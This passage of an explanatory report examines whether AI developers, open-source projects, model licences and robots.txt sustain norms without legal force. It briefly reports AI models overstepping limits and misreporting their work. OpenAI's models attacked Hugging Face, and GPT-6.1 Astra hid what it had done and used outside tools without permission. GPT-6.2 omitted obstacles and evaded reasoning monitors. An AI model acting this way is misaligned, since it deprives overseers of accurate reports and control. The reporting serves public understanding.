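Support for a joint slowdown grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

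Amodei (2026) then set out a legislative plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside developers, and government power to block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The plan answers GovAI's complaint that Anthropic wasn't asking for enough regulation, but it is no evidence that norms can work without coercion, since the head of the company that tried hardest to bind itself is asking for state enforcement against all developers.

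On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a mutual promise, in which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A shared number would help with two of the problems that undid Anthropic's promise, since companies could see when a rival had reached a limit and would have less room to argue over ambiguous tests.

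Perplexity may be the wrong measure, though. Four days later, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. The two rivals have at least started to discuss a common standard in public.

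Antitrust law may prevent even willing companies from agreeing to a slowdown. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

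American courts are suspicious of rivals who agree to compete less, and appeals to safety don't always help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had forbidden its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement between AI developers to delay their models could face the same objection.

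The subscribers still have to prove that there was an agreement, and executives who separately say the industry should slow down haven't necessarily made one. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to legislate, even for a law that would reduce competition. Amodei's plan is therefore probably safer in court than OpenAI's proposal, which asks developers to agree among themselves. In this case, antitrust law discourages developers from setting a norm without state coercion.

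Guidance from regulators could reduce the antitrust risk. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance. Without guidance, it is safer for each developer to publish its own conditional promise, as Anthropic has done, and for an independent body to report whether rivals have met the conditions. The companies would not have to negotiate with one another, though a plaintiff could still argue that matching promises amounted to an agreement.

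## Costly restraint that no law required: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it thought a company stopping alone would achieve little. Yet in the summer of 2026 OpenAI halted some of its training, and in September it abandoned a new model shortly before the planned release. Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use of its models, although the US government was punishing it for them. No law required these decisions, so if norms only follow power, something else must explain them.

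### OpenAI slows its training

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped research work in which models could run code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before resuming it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

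OpenAI gave no total cost for this, but wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden is permanent. Automated monitors now check what models do during training and testing, using about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored work. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

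OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains part of this, because its Critical level triggers requirements during development as well as before release. On 7 August the company decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It then extended the monitoring from Astra's training and evaluation runs to all use of the model with tools. This is good evidence that the framework had an effect, because an existing rule led to a new and expensive precaution. The two-week pause is weaker evidence, because OpenAI attributes it to the Hugging Face attack and may have paused only to avoid another one.

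Politics doesn't explain the pause very well. TechSpot noted that OpenAI's announcement came little more than a week after Senator Bernie Sanders warned that the Senate might act against AI companies that didn't slow down. But OpenAI described the two-week pause as already over, so it must have begun before the warning. The warning could still have influenced the announcement, or how long the largest run stayed on hold.

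OpenAI also did not wait for Anthropic, its closest rival. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Holden Karnofsky had doubted that any frontier company would pause significantly on its own because of a safety policy. OpenAI's two-week delay hardly proves him wrong, but OpenAI did accept a delay that Anthropic had not.

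### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to put its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not do so. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. For example, if a user asked such a model to fix a fault in a program, it might also change the settings of a live website and then mention only the repair.

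Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, but the press accounts don't identify who made the final decision. Under the framework, the company's leaders would have made it, with oversight from a board committee. It would be useful to know whether the leaders agreed readily or had to be persuaded. Months earlier, OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about the company's models, according to The New York Times.

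OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The commercial delay was shorter, because OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a better model. In the meantime, they could use GPT-6 Astra and two companion models, which OpenAI had launched in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

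OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $109 million a day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). If GPT-6.1 would have raised revenue by 2 per cent, a 47-day delay cost about $100 million. The 2 per cent is a guess, and the estimate leaves out the cost of wasted training and any customers who moved to a rival permanently. OpenAI probably made a real sacrifice, but a small one for a company of its size.

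The replacement makes the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 look less strict. OpenAI's safety report says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights this passage, along with OpenAI's finding that in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The shelved model may have been much worse, in which case OpenAI could have applied the same standard to both, or the standard may have slipped as the delay grew. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing both models' scores on the same tests.

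### Why OpenAI might have held back

An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A business that gives such an agent access to its computer systems may not renew the contract. If commercial caution explains the decision, OpenAI acted much as a carmaker does when it delays a car with faulty brakes, and gave up little business that it could have kept. Sales forecasts and customer trials would help test this. If trial customers preferred GPT-6.1 despite its faults and OpenAI still withheld it, commercial caution would explain less of the decision.

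Fear of liability is also a plausible motive after a year of agent incidents, some of which led to lawsuits. Had GPT-6.1 caused damage, OpenAI's own tests would have been evidence in court that the company knew of the danger. Liability is a form of coercion, so this explanation supports the power claim. One test is whether OpenAI kept using the model internally after deciding that customers shouldn't have it. Jain said that the company wanted its development to be safe whether a model stayed inside the company or went to users, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Continued internal use would cast doubt on that statement. But the attack on Hugging Face came from internal testing, so a company worried only about lawsuits might also have restricted internal use.

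Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Another incident just before a sale could cost OpenAI far more than releasing a model late, though investors also want growth. If the share sale was the main reason for OpenAI's caution, its standards should loosen after the sale.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two others who had led safety or alignment work. Records of resignation threats made before each decision would show how much the risk of losing researchers influenced it. Departures after a decision are weaker evidence, since people leave for many reasons.

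Sam Altman suggested a fifth explanation, conviction, when he wrote in August that OpenAI had "always said" it would act if capabilities outran safety. A chief executive would say this whatever the company's motive, so a better test of conviction would be a decision that OpenAI expected to remain secret, such as shelving a profitable model that neither its customers nor most of its staff knew about.

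Pressure from customers and staff, along with fear of another incident, explains the evidence at least as well as conviction does. That still counts somewhat against the power claim, since customers and staff can impose only social sanctions. But OpenAI's sacrifice was modest, and it had commercial reasons to make it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder case for the power claim because the government opposed the norm. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

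Dario Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. He argued that current AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human control, but accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence. Anthropic was willing to do a great deal of other military work.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of military systems and out of contractors' work on them, so the company can lose business well beyond its own government contracts. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Amodei's refusal, and said that its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In March, Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions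 of dollars. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was asking the court for help, but its sacrifice was probably still much larger than OpenAI's.

Two courts reached different conclusions about separate designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

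The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Under this reasoning, other developers could also lose military business if they can make their models refuse certain uses, even though that ability helps them keep promises about those uses. A developer that gives up this control avoids the objection but has to trust its customer to respect the limits.

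### What kept the limits in place

Fear of liability is a poor explanation for Anthropic's refusal. American law partly protects contractors that follow the government's specifications, and refusing brought more legal trouble than agreeing would have. The planned share sale is also a poor explanation, since few investors want the military to label a company a security risk just before they buy its shares.

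The wish to attract customers is a better explanation. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps in the days after the refusal, so some of the public evidently approved. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on this, and its business customers included military contractors who might have to stop using Claude. Records of what its leaders expected to gain and lose would help test this explanation. If the leaders thought the publicity would be worth more than the lost contracts, the refusal was less of a sacrifice than it looks.

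Conviction is hard to separate from fear of losing staff, because Anthropic has recruited many people who share its leaders' concerns. Staff pressure would be the better explanation if the leaders had favoured a compromise until employees objected, whereas a refusal before consulting anyone would point to conviction. Another test would be a classified contract that most employees couldn't examine, because a company worried mainly about its staff would have less reason to insist on the limits there.

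Anthropic could hope that judges would restrain the Pentagon, so it wasn't relying on a norm alone when it resisted. Its position after September is more informative, because it had lost in the appeals court and asked for a rehearing instead of accepting the government's terms. If Anthropic runs out of appeals and still keeps the limits, hope of winning in court will no longer explain why.

Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon, so the company's character alone can't explain both decisions. The limits were easier to keep than the promise, partly because the Pentagon asked for something specific and everyone could see whether Anthropic had agreed, whereas the pause depended on ambiguous tests. Losing a very large customer also didn't stop Anthropic from building frontier models, but a long pause might have.

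Anthropic's refusal of the contract is good evidence against the view that companies keep norms only when powerful actors support them or when keeping them requires little sacrifice. But it does not show that Anthropic could have enforced its limits if the Pentagon had accepted them. Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in an American strike on a school in Iran. A developer that can't see how the military uses its model would struggle to detect when an agreement was broken.

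### Staff as enforcers

Employees can impose a social sanction by objecting, resigning or telling outsiders what they know. Frontier developers have reason to take these sanctions seriously, because skilled researchers are scarce and can usually get a job at a rival. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff had power, but they used it to overrule the directors responsible for the company's mission.

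Staff pressure has also changed a company's policy on military AI. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025. By then many of the signatories had presumably left the company, competitors were seeking military work, and Google met less resistance.

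Resignations can also weaken later pressure from inside a company. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the people who care most about an organisation's quality leave first, those who remain are less likely to complain. The same may happen at a developer whose safety researchers resign in protest. Their departure embarrasses the company once, but it also leaves fewer people to object to the next release.

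On 9 October 2026, eleven days after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

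Both accounts could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule, and the rule may also have made it harder for METR to learn what it needed to know. OpenAI has good reason to control sensitive information, since it promised the White House to protect its model weights from insiders as well as hackers. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the three disclosed, whether METR already had permission to see it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

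Whatever the answers are, the dismissals could discourage other employees from reporting problems. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Suppose ten people know about a serious fault and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that at least one does so is about 89 per cent. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5 per cent, that falls to about 40 per cent. If secrecy means that only two people know, the same fear cuts the chance from 36 per cent to about 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and employees influence one another, but secrecy and fear clearly do more damage together than either alone.

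Employees can hold managers to a company's promises, as citizens hold governments to human rights treaties, but only if they keep their jobs. Public letters are less risky because more than a thousand people can sign one about the pace of AI development without disclosing anything confidential. But they are less useful for revealing a fault in a particular model.

OpenAI has since given outsiders more formal access. On 16 November it announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. METR's inclusion is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it did not fire the researchers for cooperating with evaluators, though the company may also have wanted to repair its reputation. An official channel is safer for employees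 than an improvised one if they can use it to raise subjects their managers would rather avoid. The pilot will be more informative if an assessor publishes a finding that OpenAI dislikes and the employees who helped uncover it keep their jobs.

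## Open-source projects, model licences and robots.txt

Researchers can put pressure on a frontier developer because it needs their work. The maintainers of an open-source project, whose code anyone may use and change, can similarly put pressure on people who want to contribute, because they can reject the contributions. Model licences and robots.txt files have weaker enforcement. A company that releases an AI model under a licence can sue people who break its conditions, but it rarely does. A website owner can use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away, but the file can't block them.

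### The university that Linux banned

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Contributors send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where maintainers review them and decide which to accept. In August 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to submit deliberately flawed patches to see whether reviewers would notice. Kernel developers criticised the experiment when they learned of it later that year, and the researchers defended their method. The university had submitted nearly 400 other patches since 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*.

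In April 2021 another batch of patches from the University of Minnesota aroused suspicion. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reports that they came from a separate project on finding bugs automatically, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, had lost patience. He asked other developers to stop accepting patches from anyone at the university and to review its earlier ones. The university's *Linux incident* records that the computer science department suspended the research on 21 April and that the researchers apologised three days later. They also withdrew a paper about the experiment that a leading security conference had accepted.

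The experiment had done little damage. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. Corbet's *A statement on the UMN mess* (2021) notes that even before finishing its review, the board thought the vast majority of the university's patches were in good faith. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said the affair was not a huge technical problem but was "obviously a breach of trust", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds responds to Linux banning University of Minnesota*. The maintainers were defending a norm of honesty, which they need because they can't check every patch for malice.

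The ban changed conduct after months of complaints had produced only a defence of the method. The department acted almost as soon as the whole university lost access. Banning the whole university was unfair to its other contributors, but it gave the people with authority over the researchers a reason to step in. The advisory board then recommended an internal review of patches and a guide to good practice, according to *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, and the kernel's documentation has included guidelines for researchers since 2022.

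### Why exclusion works, and on whom

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined how people share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water without exhausting them. She compared arrangements that had lasted for generations, some for centuries, with others that had failed. In the lasting ones, users or people who answered to them monitored how the resource was used. Penalties were small for a first offence and larger for repeated or serious ones. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone on the common land out of season could demand money or sake on the spot.

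A small fine can work because most people are willing to follow a rule if others do too. It reminds the offender of the rule and shows everyone else that breaches get noticed, without driving away someone who made a mistake or had a bad year. Ostrom's villages could impose fines and sometimes confiscate tools, so they had some power to compel. But they mostly made and applied the rules themselves, and needed the state to do little more than recognise their right to do so.

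Open-source projects have both features. Anyone can read a patch and the discussion about it, and maintainers usually ask for changes, then ignore or reject poor work, before they ban anybody. A ban is only a social sanction, since the university could still use Linux. It hurts because contributors want their code in the version that everyone else uses. A contributor whose code is refused can keep a separate copy of the kernel, but has to adapt that code every time the official version changes.

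Exclusion works less well on people with no reputation to lose. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a small compression program included in many Linux systems, and then added a hidden way to break into those systems. An engineer found it by chance in March 2024 after noticing that logins took half a second too long. The project could ban the name, but whoever was behind it could start again under another. In July 2026 an AI agent broke a real project's rules during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Banning such an agent achieves little unless its operator also loses something by it.

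The threat of exclusion would influence a frontier developer where it wants something that the community controls. A company that needs a change to Linux so that its chips run faster has a good reason to stay on good terms with the maintainers. But no maintainer can stop a company from running Linux in its data centres or training a model on public code, and large companies employ many of the people who maintain the kernel. Frontier developers also don't build their models in a shared project that could refuse their work. An industry body could exclude a careless developer from meetings and shared safety research, but the developer could still train models.

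### Rules on AI-written code

AI coding tools have since made monitoring much harder for maintainers. A contributor can now produce a plausible patch in minutes, while a volunteer may need an hour to find that it's wrong. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024. NetBSD, another operating system, followed in May with a rule that presumes such code is "tainted" and requires written approval before anyone adds it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code*. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, adopted a ban in 2025.

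RedMonk's *Generative AI policy landscape in open source* (2026) first covered the policies of 32 organisations and later 86. At first, bans on AI-written contributions were mostly in software where mistakes are especially dangerous, such as operating systems. They have since spread to the image editor GIMP, the game OpenTTD and the code-hosting software Forgejo. RedMonk found that most policies give more weight to code quality and reviewers' workload than to copyright. Even strict projects often allow AI-written documentation or translations. The survey covers only projects that have a policy, so it can't show how common bans are. Early in 2026 RedMonk thought the vast majority of projects were still undecided.

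Other large projects, including the Linux kernel, the compiler project LLVM and the Linux distribution Fedora, accept AI-written code but keep a person responsible for each contribution, according to CodeNote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* tells projects to review such code like any other. These rules are easier to apply than a ban because a maintainer can see whether a named person answers questions about a patch, but often can't tell whether a model wrote it. Gentoo's ban covers only contributions to Gentoo, so Gentoo can still distribute a kernel containing AI-assisted code.

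Some open-source projects have stopped trying to judge every stranger's work. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg ended payments for reports of security flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, after receiving many worthless AI-written reports. That month the drawing program tldraw began automatically closing code submissions from outsiders. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, had noticed that his own AI tool was writing poor descriptions of problems, which contributors then gave to their AI tools to solve. Ghostty, a program for typing commands, began requiring newcomers to have someone vouch for them.

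The Minnesota case shows that exclusion can change behaviour without a court or regulator. It doesn't show that exclusion could enforce a large sacrifice, because obeying the rules of an open-source project usually requires little from a contributor beyond honesty and patience. As AI made careless contributions easier to produce, maintainers kept their right to refuse code but gave up some of the openness that had made their projects attractive. This fits Ostrom's finding that the arrangements that lasted also had clear limits on who may use a resource.

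### Licences that restrict use

Traditional open-source licences let people use software for any purpose. In 2022 the research collaboration BigScience released its language model BLOOM under a licence that forbade certain uses, and the image generator Stable Diffusion soon followed with a similar one. Both licences belong to a family called OpenRAIL (RAIL stands for Responsible AI Licence). They let anyone use, modify and share the model, but forbid uses such as exploiting children or giving medical advice. Anyone who passes the model on must bind the next user to the same restrictions.

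Meta's terms for its Llama models include a similar list of forbidden uses and require companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes that Google's terms for Gemma require anyone who shares the model, or a modified version, to include a copy of the agreement. This duty matters because a contract normally binds only those who accept it. If someone re-uploads the model without the terms, the next person to download it may never learn about them.

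Open-source licences can be legally enforceable. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that someone who broke the conditions of an open-source licence for model railway software could be liable for copyright infringement. A model's weights differ from that software because a computer calculates them during training instead of a person writing them. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably doesn't protect weights, and that contract claims face obstacles of their own. Developers may therefore have less power to enforce model licences than the wording suggests.

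Developers also have little reason to enforce their licences. A forbidden use usually harms somebody other than the developer, and often happens on a private computer where the developer can't see it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta replied that this was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no practical way to stop them. Within days it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, although its terms forbade military uses. Meta was entitled to make an exception to its own rule, but anyone who had relied on the licence to prevent military use had no say.

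### Terms lost between Hugging Face and GitHub

The best data on model licences concern whether people pass the terms on, which is easier to observe than how they use a model. For *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They excluded programs that only mentioned a model in a comment by checking for about 11,000 patterns of code that run one, which left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models.

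The researchers compared each model's licence with that of the program using it. By their rules, 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and a program (35.5 per cent) broke the model's licence. Programs were least likely to keep licences written specially for AI models, which often restrict use. Only 0.4 per cent of the programs that used models with such licences kept this kind of licence, and most adopted a permissive one, which allows almost any use.

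The rate of 35.5 per cent depends heavily on how the team interpreted those AI licences. Programs that replaced an AI licence with a permissive one account for 109,214 of the breaches. Without them, 19,354 remain, or 5.3 per cent of all links. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two older tables of compatible licences, the rate was 1.1 per cent with one and 3.2 per cent with the other. They reasonably argue that those tables leave out the special terms of AI licences. But many programs contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, where the original terms are still posted. A permissive licence on such a program may cover only the programmer's own code, so some of the breaches counted may not be legal breaches.

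*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to become looser when people adapt a model, even where the original terms forbid this. It attributes the change to social and commercial pressure for openness, which seems to outweigh the fear of a lawsuit.

Passing on a licence takes almost no effort, so the high rate of failure to do so doesn't fit the view that organisations keep easy promises and break demanding ones. Ignorance is a better explanation, and it supports what Chayes and Chayes said about treaties. Jewitt and colleagues' software could suggest a licence that would have solved the problem in 86.4 per cent of the conflicts between models and programs. Clearer defaults on Hugging Face and GitHub might therefore improve compliance more than a few lawsuits would, though they would not stop a user who knows the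 terms and intends to ignore them. None of this research measures how many people were deterred from a forbidden use, so the restrictions' effect on conduct is unknown.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that offers a model only through its own website can change the model, switch it off or block a user. It loses this control once it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy them and run the model elsewhere. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta got some copies removed, but people kept sharing others.

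Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on further training that undid most of the safety training in the largest Llama 2 chat model. Anyone judging whether weights are safe to release therefore has to consider what the model could do after someone tampers with it. A testing norm must also work before release, because punishing a developer afterwards cannot recall the weights.

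OpenAI set an early example with GPT-2, a text generator that it released in four stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, while it watched for misuse. Before publishing the weights of its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, it used a more demanding test. It trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach the High level of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had delayed the release in July to run more safety tests, and Sam Altman said one reason was that weights can't be withdrawn.

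That delay was short, but no law required it, and OpenAI could have released the models after only the ordinary tests it runs on its other products. Its framework gave the tests a clear purpose, since a High result would have made publication very hard to justify. It is less clear that the practice has become an industry norm. The Seoul commitments cover both open and closed models but let each company choose how to test. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both publish weights, still had no safety framework in mid-2026. A developer that skips such tests can release sooner, and users who want a capable free model have little reason to punish it.

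### A file that asks crawlers to stay out

Search engines use programs called crawlers to visit websites and copy their pages. In 1994 Martijn Koster proposed that site owners list the pages they wanted crawlers to avoid in a file called robots.txt. The file can set rules for all crawlers or for particular ones, so a site can admit Google's and ask OpenAI's to stay out. The method became a formal internet standard only in 2022. That standard, *RFC 9309* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, says that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". It advises owners who need real protection to use another method, such as a password, and warns that listing a private page in the file makes its location public.

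For most of its history, robots.txt restricted search engines little, because most sites wanted them to visit. Even in spring 2024, Google sent websites about 454 visitors for every 100 visits by its crawler, according to *State of the Bots* (2025) by TollBit, which sells tools for charging AI companies for access to websites. Websites get far fewer visitors in return from AI applications, which in spring 2025 read an average of 135 pages live for each visitor they sent back, by TollBit's figures. A site that admits AI crawlers may now help chatbots replace it.

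Site owners reacted quickly once they understood what their pages were worth as training data. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined the websites behind several large collections of training text. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of that text under restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5 per cent, and to over a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites, as *terms.txt* (2026) reports. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 25.2 per cent of the thousand most visited websites excluded GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, by 2025. Developers who obeyed robots.txt now had to go without valuable text or pay for it. OpenAI had signed almost 40 licensing agreements with publishers by the summer of 2025.

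### Do AI crawlers obey?

In an early test of seven AI crawlers, six obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised, and the seventh, ByteDance's Bytespider, did not. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and Savage, 2024) concludes that the file offers limited protection against crawlers that ignore it and that active blocking protects a site better.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment at Duke University. The researchers used four versions of robots.txt on one busy university website, each for two weeks. The first excluded almost nothing, the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third limited most crawlers to one section of the site, and the fourth excluded most of them entirely. The researchers compared each crawler's behaviour with what it did under the first version, which let them separate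 the effect of the file from what the crawler would have done anyway.

On average, crawlers complied with the request to wait 62 per cent of the time, with the partial ban 31 per cent and with the full ban 26 per cent. Many were already waiting 30 seconds before they were asked to, so the first figure partly reflects shallow compliance. Compliance also varied widely between crawlers. In the table, compliance with the partial ban is the share of a crawler's requests that went to permitted pages or to robots.txt itself. For the full ban, only requests for robots.txt count as compliant.

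| Crawler | Operator | Operator promised to obey | Partial ban | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | Sources differ | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

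Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers obey strict rules less often than lenient ones on average, but those that collect AI training data obeyed the full ban more often than either milder request. OpenAI's crawlers may have scored oddly because they were slow to detect the partial ban, though the data can't confirm this. A university website is also an easy test, because a developer loses much less by skipping it than by skipping a national newspaper. The experiment can't identify crawlers disguised as something else.

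Later evidence is less favourable, particularly for programs that fetch a page because a chatbot user has just asked about it. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues found that ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's program of this kind, opened pages that robots.txt excluded on a web server they had set up. OpenAI stated in its documentation at the time that the program obeyed robots.txt. According to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026), the company removed that statement in December 2025. It now says the rules may not apply because a person started the request, and Perplexity takes the same position. Google wrote in March 2026 that its programs of this kind generally ignore robots.txt, while Anthropic says all its crawlers obey it.

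The exception for users has some logic, since a chatbot that opens a page on request is acting much like a person's browser, which doesn't consult robots.txt. But the user then reads the chatbot's summary, often without visiting the site or seeing its advertisements, which is the harm many site owners wanted to prevent. OpenAI made the exception explicit only after researchers had caught its program breaking the stated rule, so it narrowed its promise once keeping it became inconvenient, as has happened with safety frameworks.

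TollBit reported that the share of AI requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3 per cent at the end of 2024 to 13.26 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. By the last quarter of 2025 it was 30 per cent, and 42 per cent for ChatGPT-User, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. TollBit profits when publishers worry about crawlers, and it counts every request for an excluded page as a violation, whether or not the operator has promised to obey robots.txt.

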